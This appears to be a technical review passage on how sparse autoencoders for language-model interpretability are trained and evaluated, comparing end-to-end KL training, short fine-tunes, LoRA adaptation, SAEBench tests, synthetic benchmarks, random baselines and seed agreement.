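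Because this loss contains no squared error, a reconstruction can score well by producing the right output from the wrong activation. Suppose a later layer computes the logit of a plural verb as $x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ represents that the subject is plural and $x_2$ represents that the word "both" has appeared. The original activation $(3, 0)$ and the reconstruction $(0, 1.5)$ both give a logit of 3. If nothing else in the model uses these two numbers, the KL divergence is zero, although the squared error of 11.25 is larger than the activation's squared length of 9. A researcher who read the latents would wrongly conclude that the model chose the verb because of "both".

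Braun and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they added a further term, which compares the activations at later layers with those of the unmodified model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the spliced layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. In the example, the residual stream at the next layer would still contain $(0, 1.5)$ where the original has $(3, 0)$, so the combined loss would be high.

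The sum leaves out the spliced layer so that the autoencoder can drop information that no later layer uses. This only partly works, because the residual stream carries most of an error forward, so a penalty on the error one layer later also penalises much of the error at the splice.

### Fewer latents for the same loss increase

Braun and colleagues trained all three versions on GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens of web text and dictionaries of 46,080 latents. The table compares autoencoders on the residual stream just before layer 6 that have similar loss increases. A latent counts as in use if it activated at least once on 500,000 tokens. The last column gives the average length of the reconstruction as a share of the original's, excluding the first position.

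| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase | Length of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (ordinary) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 92% |
| KL divergence (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 31% |
| KL divergence and later layers (combined) | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 56% |

The end-to-end autoencoder needed 40 per cent as many active latents as the ordinary one for the same loss increase. At equal L0, between 50 and 300 active latents, both new versions raised the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as the ordinary one.

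The relative advantage of end-to-end training is smaller near the end of the model. At layer 10, an ordinary autoencoder with an L0 of 75 raised the loss by 0.202 nats, compared with 0.131 for an end-to-end one with an L0 of 62. At layer 2, where both had an L0 of about 18, the increases were 0.101 and 0.043 nats.

End-to-end training is slower, because every step runs the original model, runs it again with the splice, and does a backward pass through the later layers. At layer 6 it took 11 hours and 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 4 hours and 45 minutes for ordinary training. Extra computation does not seem to explain the better results, since neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training text noticeably improved the ordinary autoencoder.

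At layer 10, for example, ordinary training wastes latents on a direction that has little effect on the model's output after the first position. Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 latents in the ordinary autoencoder that point away from the first principal component, but only two such latents in the combined one. This component lies almost exactly along the direction of the massive activations at the first position. The combined autoencoder reconstructed it faithfully at that position but poorly elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.26 between original and reconstruction. The poor reconstruction was nearly harmless, because replacing the component after the first position with its value from another text gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, lower than for any other of the first 30 principal components.

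### The same predictions by a different route

The purely end-to-end autoencoder increased the loss by the same amount as the ordinary one, but its squared error was much larger at every later layer. The later layers therefore received quite different vectors from those in the original model and still produced similar predictions, so a small loss increase does not show that the model computes its predictions in the usual way.

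Part of the error comes from the reconstruction being too short. A reconstruction with 31 per cent of the right length has a squared error of at least $0.69^2 \approx 48$ per cent of the activation's squared length, even if its direction is perfect. As with milder shrinkage, layer normalisation corrects the length only in the next block's input. The residual stream itself stays too short, so that block's output gets about three times its usual weight there.

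The L1 penalty probably causes the shrinkage by making latents smaller. In ordinary training, squared error limits this effect. KL divergence limits it only to the extent that length affects the predictions, and length affects them less near the end of the model. The end-to-end reconstructions had 67 per cent of the original length at layer 2, 31 per cent at layer 6 and 15 per cent at layer 10. Layer 10 had the greatest shrinkage even though its penalty was only half as strong as layer 6's. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, so its reconstructions may shrink much less under the same training.

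Length is only part of the explanation. Normalising the activations before comparing them greatly improved the explained variance of both new versions, but the ordinary autoencoder's was still higher. The new versions' reconstructions were also less accurate in direction at the spliced layer.

Repeated training runs give further evidence that KL divergence alone constrains the latents too little. When trained from different random seeds, two ordinary autoencoders learned similar latents, as did two combined ones, but two purely end-to-end autoencoders learned quite different latents. Many dictionaries seem to reproduce the model's output, and the end-to-end loss does not favour the one that matches the model's own computation.

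The combined version largely fixes this. At later layers its squared error was close to the ordinary autoencoder's, while its loss increase at a given L0 was about as low as the purely end-to-end version's.

### When the test becomes the target

Researchers had been using the loss increase to judge autoencoders that weren't trained to reduce it. Training on the model's output invites an objection based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. On this view, preserving the network's predictions is part of what makes an explanation good, so it makes sense to optimise for it directly.

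The reply is partly convincing, because an autoencoder that loses what the model needs is a poor basis for an explanation, whatever it was trained on. But a low loss increase also used to be evidence that the reconstruction contained the information the model normally uses, and their own purely end-to-end autoencoder shows that this no longer follows.

Adding the later layers to the loss repairs the autoencoder, but it makes squared error at those layers another training target. Low error there is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary autoencoder. Agreement between random seeds was not a training target, so it is stronger evidence for the combined version.

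### A short fine-tune instead of a long run

Karvonen found a way to get most of the benefit with less compute. He trained the autoencoder on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 per cent of a typical training run. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the loss increase, so an autoencoder that raised the loss by 0.10 nats would raise it by 0.05 to 0.08 afterwards.

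Ordinary training can save much more compute than Braun and colleagues' training times suggest. It needs only one forward pass to collect activations, can stop that pass at the chosen layer and can reuse the activations for several autoencoders. Karvonen estimates that giving up all three for six autoencoders in the middle of a model multiplies the compute needed to collect activations by up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$. Ordinary training can also shuffle the activations so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts, whereas end-to-end training has to keep each text together.

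On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen compared the short fine-tune with training on KL divergence and squared error together from the start. He measured squared error at the spliced layer, whereas Braun and colleagues measured theirs at later layers. Both methods used 500 million tokens. With 40, 80 and 160 active latents, the fine-tune did as well or better in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and was still improving when training ended, so very sparse autoencoders may need a longer fine-tune.

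#### Balancing the two losses

KL divergence and squared error have different units, and Karvonen found that one could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the other, depending on the model, the layer and any rescaling. He therefore recalculates their relative weight for every batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

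If a batch has an MSE of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.02, $\alpha$ is 100 and each term contributes 1 to the total. The total always equals the MSE, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps roughly the same strength during fine-tuning.

The formula looks as if the KL divergence cancels out. It would, if training took the dependence of $\alpha$ on the two losses into account. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the same rule and state that $\alpha$ counts as a constant when they compute gradients. The gradient is then

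$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\nabla\text{MSE} + \frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}\nabla\mathrm{KL}\Big) = \frac{\text{MSE}}{2}\,\nabla\big(\ln\text{MSE} + \ln\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

A 1 per cent fall in KL divergence thus counts as much in training as a 1 per cent fall in squared error, whatever their units. Halving the KL divergence would also outweigh almost doubling the squared error, so the rule does not guarantee that the reconstruction stays accurate. McDougall and colleagues add a setting that adjusts the weight of the KL term. They fine-tuned only a few of their autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models in this way.

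Keeping squared error in the training loss seems to do very little harm to the model's predictions. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the loss on new text was almost the same as with both terms, but the squared error was significantly worse. Many reconstructions give about equally good predictions, and the squared error term selects one that is also close to the original activation.

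### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen and colleagues keep the autoencoder fixed and adapt the language model. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. They train only $A$ and $B$, to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the adapted model with the reconstruction spliced in and the original model without it.

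Training on only 15 million tokens reduced the loss increase for Gemma 2 autoencoders by 30 to 55 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, an adapted model with an ordinary TopK autoencoder reached a loss of 2.57 nats after about 12 hours of training, while an end-to-end autoencoder took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end autoencoder reached a lower loss than the adapted model after more than six days.

Adaptation improved predictions on average, but on 37 per cent of tokens the adapted model predicted worse than the unadapted one with the same autoencoder. On MMLU and HellaSwag, adaptation restored between 26 and 45 per cent of the points that the three Gemma models had lost through splicing. It helped most when several autoencoders were spliced in at once. With seven in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

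Chen and colleagues also checked whether the adapted model computed its predictions differently from the original model, as GPT-2 had with the purely end-to-end autoencoder. It did not, and its activations after the splice were slightly closer to the original model's than they had been before adaptation. A likely reason is that the autoencoder had already been trained on squared error and stayed frozen, so it could not shrink its output or switch to other directions.

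The drawback is that the researcher is studying a changed model. Suppose an autoencoder loses the information that a subject is plural. An adapted later layer might learn to recover it from earlier words, and the model would again choose the right verb form. A researcher who traced the circuit would then find a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a changed model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that anyone who splices in an autoencoder is better off with a combination whose predictions are closer to the original model's. They have not shown that circuits found in the adapted model are more faithful.

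Karvonen's comparison weakens the case for accepting this drawback of adapting the model. On Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the autoencoder gave a slightly lower loss than adapting every layer, and a much lower loss than adapting only the layers after the autoencoder.

### One easily corrected error?

Fine-tuning removes much of the same damage as a simple linear correction. Karvonen placed a small linear layer after a frozen autoencoder and got about 60 per cent of the improvement fine-tuning gave. Adding the same kind of layer to an autoencoder he had already fine-tuned hardly helped.

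If fine-tuning and the linear layer corrected separate errors, their gains should roughly add up. For example, if the loss increase is 0.10 nats, fine-tuning removes 0.040 and the linear layer removes 0.024, then together they would remove about 0.064 and leave 0.036. In practice, using both left about as much as fine-tuning alone, which would be 0.060 in this example. Karvonen concludes that autoencoders trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

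The corrections can also be very simple. A rank-2 change to the autoencoder's weight matrices gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adapting only the first of the layers after the splice gave 88 per cent of the benefit of adapting them all.

The evidence for a single source is only suggestive because all these methods train on the same KL divergence. The more flexible methods may correct everything the simpler ones can, whether that is one error or several.

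Nor has anyone identified the error. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty can't be the answer, because Karvonen's autoencoder in these comparisons was a TopK one. Another natural guess is that squared error gives the wrong weight to the directions the model cares about. That may affect which latents the autoencoder learns, but a short calculation shows that it can't explain the success of a linear layer placed after them. If ordinary training has found the best decoder for its latents $z$, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every latent, so $\mathbb{E}[e z^\top] = 0$. Now weight the error by any fixed sensitivity matrix $F$ and ask whether a different decoder would do better:

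$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W_{\text{dec}}}\,\mathbb{E}[e^\top F e] = -2F\,\mathbb{E}[e z^\top] = 0.$$

The same decoder is best for every fixed weighting. Adding a linear layer after the autoencoder is equivalent to changing the decoder, so it could not help either.

Its success must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. The model's sensitivity changes from one context to the next, many errors are too large for the quadratic formula, and errors at one position affect predictions at later ones. Ordinary training may also not yet have found the best decoder.

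### Do the latents get better?

Karvonen tested his autoencoders on SAEBench, which includes practical tasks such as removing one concept from a classifier without disturbing others. The table shows which way the scores moved compared with ordinary training. The fine-tuned autoencoders are from the benchmark's published set. The last column is for TopK autoencoders trained on KL divergence and squared error from the start.

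| Test | ReLU, fine-tuned | TopK, fine-tuned | TopK, both losses throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a spurious cue from a classifier | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Disabling one classifier but not others | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Changing one fact but not related ones | Better | Worse | Worse |

The changes were small and inconsistent for the fine-tuned TopK autoencoders. ReLU autoencoders improved substantially when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent. When Karvonen trained the TopK autoencoders from scratch in another experiment, the same fine-tune slightly lowered their scores on the first two tests in the table.

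The last column is more worrying, because these autoencoders increased the loss about as much as the fine-tuned ones did. Karvonen suggests that they learned different latents that work equally well for prediction. The lack of shuffling may also have hurt them, although raising the batch size from 2 to 32 texts during fine-tuning made little difference to the scores. Alternatively, he says, end-to-end latents may be more faithful to a tangled computation and so do worse on tests that favour tidy concepts.

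Braun and colleagues found no such drawback in a narrower test. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict the latent's activations. At similar L0, the ordinary and combined autoencoders scored about the same.

Chen and colleagues report better scores on several SAEBench tests after adapting Gemma-2-2B. For example, the best score for removing a spurious cue rose from 0.448 to 0.526. The autoencoder's weights did not change, so the improvement came from the activations it received rather than from better latents.

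### Later uses of the method

Work since 2025 has mostly adopted the short fine-tune or borrowed parts of it. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applies the fine-tune to transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. It reports that fine-tuning can improve the model's performance with the transcoder in place. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses Karvonen's rule to scale a loss term to the size of the FVU.

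Training on KL divergence alone is still used as a baseline. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) replaces activations with reconstructions over a stretch of text, and trains one autoencoder on the predictions within that stretch and another on the predictions after it. The second loss rewards preserving information that attention carries forward to later tokens, but not information that affects only the next token.

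*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, instead trains the autoencoder so that simple readouts, refitted to the reconstructions, can still recover what they could from the original activations. This protects information in the activation whether or not the model uses it to predict the next token. But the language model's later layers are not refitted, and the paper states that its guarantee does not extend to them.

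No study from 2026 seems to have repeated Braun and colleagues' comparison of errors at later layers on a larger model. Their finding that the purely end-to-end version leads to different computations in later layers is based on GPT-2 small, using ReLU autoencoders and an L1 penalty that encourages reconstructions with small norms.

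## Does a good score on both measures mean good features?

An autoencoder can score perfectly on both measures and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent. It has no squared error, and splicing it into the model doesn't change the model's predictions. But each latent stands for a whole activation, so the code doesn't break activations into parts.

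No real autoencoder comes close to this limit. A single latent whose direction is the nearest to the activation, at an angle $\theta$, leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ times the activation's squared length. Keeping this fraction below 1 per cent for every possible activation in 768 dimensions would take more than $10^{767}$ directions. Real autoencoders therefore have to reuse each latent in many contexts, and researchers hope that this pushes the latents towards the features the model uses.

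### Testing the latents directly

*SAEBench* combines eight tests, only one of which measures fidelity.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts with the reconstruction spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and use the description to predict where it activates |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as a text's language |
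| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases it should cover |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, but not others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |
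| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |

Its developers trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and found that better fidelity at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better scores on the other tests. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered for every design but made absorption worse.

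Absorption shows how fidelity and useful latents can conflict. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", so its activation for "short" contains both. A dictionary with a separate latent for each direction needs two active latents to reconstruct that activation. A dictionary whose "short" latent includes both directions reconstructs it equally well with one, and can use another active latent for something else. At equal L0, the second dictionary should have lower error. But its "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "short", so a researcher who relies on that latent to find words starting with S will miss "short".

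*Matryoshka* autoencoders discourage this by training nested dictionaries together. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on, and the loss adds up their squared errors. If a small dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", it has to activate the "starts with S" latent on "short" too. The extra loss terms trade off against the accuracy of the full reconstruction.

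On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered slightly less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK ones. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token.) But at the usual sparsity levels, the Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight tests. This advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M.

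### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests autoencoders on activations generated from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so they could represent the correct dictionary.

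When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in language models, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, largely the most common ones.

Common features account for much of the variance, which explains part of this result. The features' probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features supplies about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all feature activity. This is 55 per cent for $q = 0.08$ and 99 per cent for $q = 0.43$. If the recovered features were the most common ones, a dictionary that lacked the features behind almost half of the activity explained as much variance as one that had the features behind nearly all of it. The first dictionary must then have approximated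 the missing features with directions that match none of them.

With equally common features, the three weaker designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, although BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a more realistic synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations better by exploiting the interference between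 overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on this benchmark and got a different result. Matryoshka came last on both explained variance and feature recovery, and TopK came first on both, so explained variance would have identified the best dictionary. The two groups used different training settings and recovery scores, and neither group explains why their results for Matryoshka differ. Even when explained variance ranks the designs correctly, it can be high when feature recovery is poor. BatchTopK with 20 active latents explained 80 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32.

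### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders for language models with three restricted versions. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder directions in the same way. The third lets the decoder directions change but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. Everything else trains as usual. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, using the better of two ways of drawing the random directions.

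| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The nearly random decoder also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version. Its explained variance matched that of a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, and splicing it into the model raised the loss by about the same amount, sometimes less. A dictionary can therefore match a standard design on both measures even if its directions stay close to random.

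Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. They use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. A baseline's explained variance of 0.785, compared with 0.852 for the trained autoencoder, also means 45 per cent more error. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, the trained autoencoder had significantly higher explained variance every time, but it was significantly better at one-latent probing in only 21 and at RAVEL in 20. Explained variance distinguished trained autoencoders from random ones more often than the feature tests did.

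The nearly random decoder can also learn a good deal. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other chosen direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fixed decoder is a stricter test of the directions, but its encoder still trains, so a latent can learn to detect a concept even though its decoder direction is random.

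### Predicting the effect of several latents

Researchers often study latents one at a time and then combine them into an explanation or an intervention. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) test whether the separate effects add up. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents and remove different subsets of their contributions, leaving the rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, unchanged. They measure a behaviour $g(S)$, such as the logit difference between two answers, when only the subset $S$ of these latents remains.

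Their measure, the *SAE additivity residual* (SAR), is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best additive model fails to explain:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_S[g(S)]}, \qquad a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

Two latents might give a logit difference of 0 when both are absent, 1 when only one is present and 3 when both are present. The best additive model predicts −0.25, 1.25 and 2.75 for these cases, so it is off by 0.25 in each. The squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 1.1875, so the SAR is about 0.05.

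In the main experiments, with three models and six behaviours, the median SAR was between 0.015 and 0.082, so adding up separate effects usually worked well. Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same sum and spanned the same space. By this test, the original latents were better than arbitrary directions, with a lower SAR in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, for example 0.022 against 0.120 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B.

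Reconstruction error did not predict how well the additive model worked. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders at one layer of Gemma-3 1B on two kinds of prediction error. *Sign error* is how often the additive model gets the direction of a change wrong. *Selection regret* is how far the additive model's top-ranked subset falls short of the best subset tested. The table gives rank correlations over 1,800 cases per behaviour.

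| Behaviour | Sign error with FVU | Regret with FVU | Sign error with SAR | Regret with SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Naming the indirect object | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

The experiment was likely to find a weak relation with FVU, because it keeps the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so the error can't damage the predictions. SAR also has an advantage, since it measures the misfit of the same additive model whose mistakes it is supposed to predict. The near-zero correlations still matter for anyone who keeps the error term in a circuit and edits the latents, because a low FVU doesn't indicate that the edits will combine predictably.

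### Agreement between training runs

If an autoencoder has found the model's own features, another run with a different random seed should find them too. Researchers often test this by matching each latent's direction with the most similar one from the other run and averaging the cosine similarities. They compare the result with the score for random dictionaries, which is above zero because the best match among many random directions will have some similarity by chance.

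In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer for an algorithmic task with numbers modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between runs was still no better than random. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 further epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. In Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for every dictionary width tested, given enough training.

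The gap can be easy to miss. When Liu revived latents that had stopped activating, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but then fell below that of ordinary training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar results for short training runs, where agreement stayed within 1.5 per cent of the random level although reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training made the directions more alike, but agreement on when latents activate and what they do lagged behind.

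In one of Korznikov and colleagues' training runs, a JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of its training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting values. Two runs that started from different values would still disagree at that point, which suggests why runs can score well without learning the same latents. Longer training can bring agreement, and Braun and colleagues found similar latents across seeds in ordinary GPT-2 autoencoders. But agreement doesn't prove that the latents are right, since two runs can make the same error, such as absorbing "starts with S" into a latent for "short".

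### How reliable are the feature tests?

The feature tests also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
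|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the random-baseline study, the trained autoencoder beat the best baseline on the five-dataset probing test by only 0.029. The test is noisy enough that it can easily miss a real difference, even when the results are averaged over three runs.

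SCR and TPP have a more serious problem. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on. That alone doesn't show that the tests are flawed, because absorption could make latents worse while reconstruction improves. But on synthetic data, SCR with many latents deleted was negatively correlated with true feature quality, a result that doesn't depend on assuming latents improve with training. Chanin recommends against using either test. *SAEBench* reports that autoencoders for a trained model generally scored much higher than those for a randomly initialised one, except on TPP.

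This weakens the case for Matryoshka, since SCR and TPP are two of the tests on which it scored best. Its results on absorption and RAVEL still support it, as does Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. The inconsistent changes in feature scores after fine-tuning on KL divergence are also hard to interpret with tests this noisy.

No feature test separated autoencoders as clearly as MSE did. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training runs each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. But Chanin points out that a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Massive activations can also inflate explained variance for reasons unrelated to the latents.

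How much fidelity a researcher needs depends on the claim. A dictionary whose only latent detects Arabic text perfectly would still have a normalised error close to 1. It could not show how the model translates an Arabic sentence, because almost everything the later layers use would be in the reconstruction error. A claim about the whole computation requires low error and a small loss increase, however good the individual latents are.
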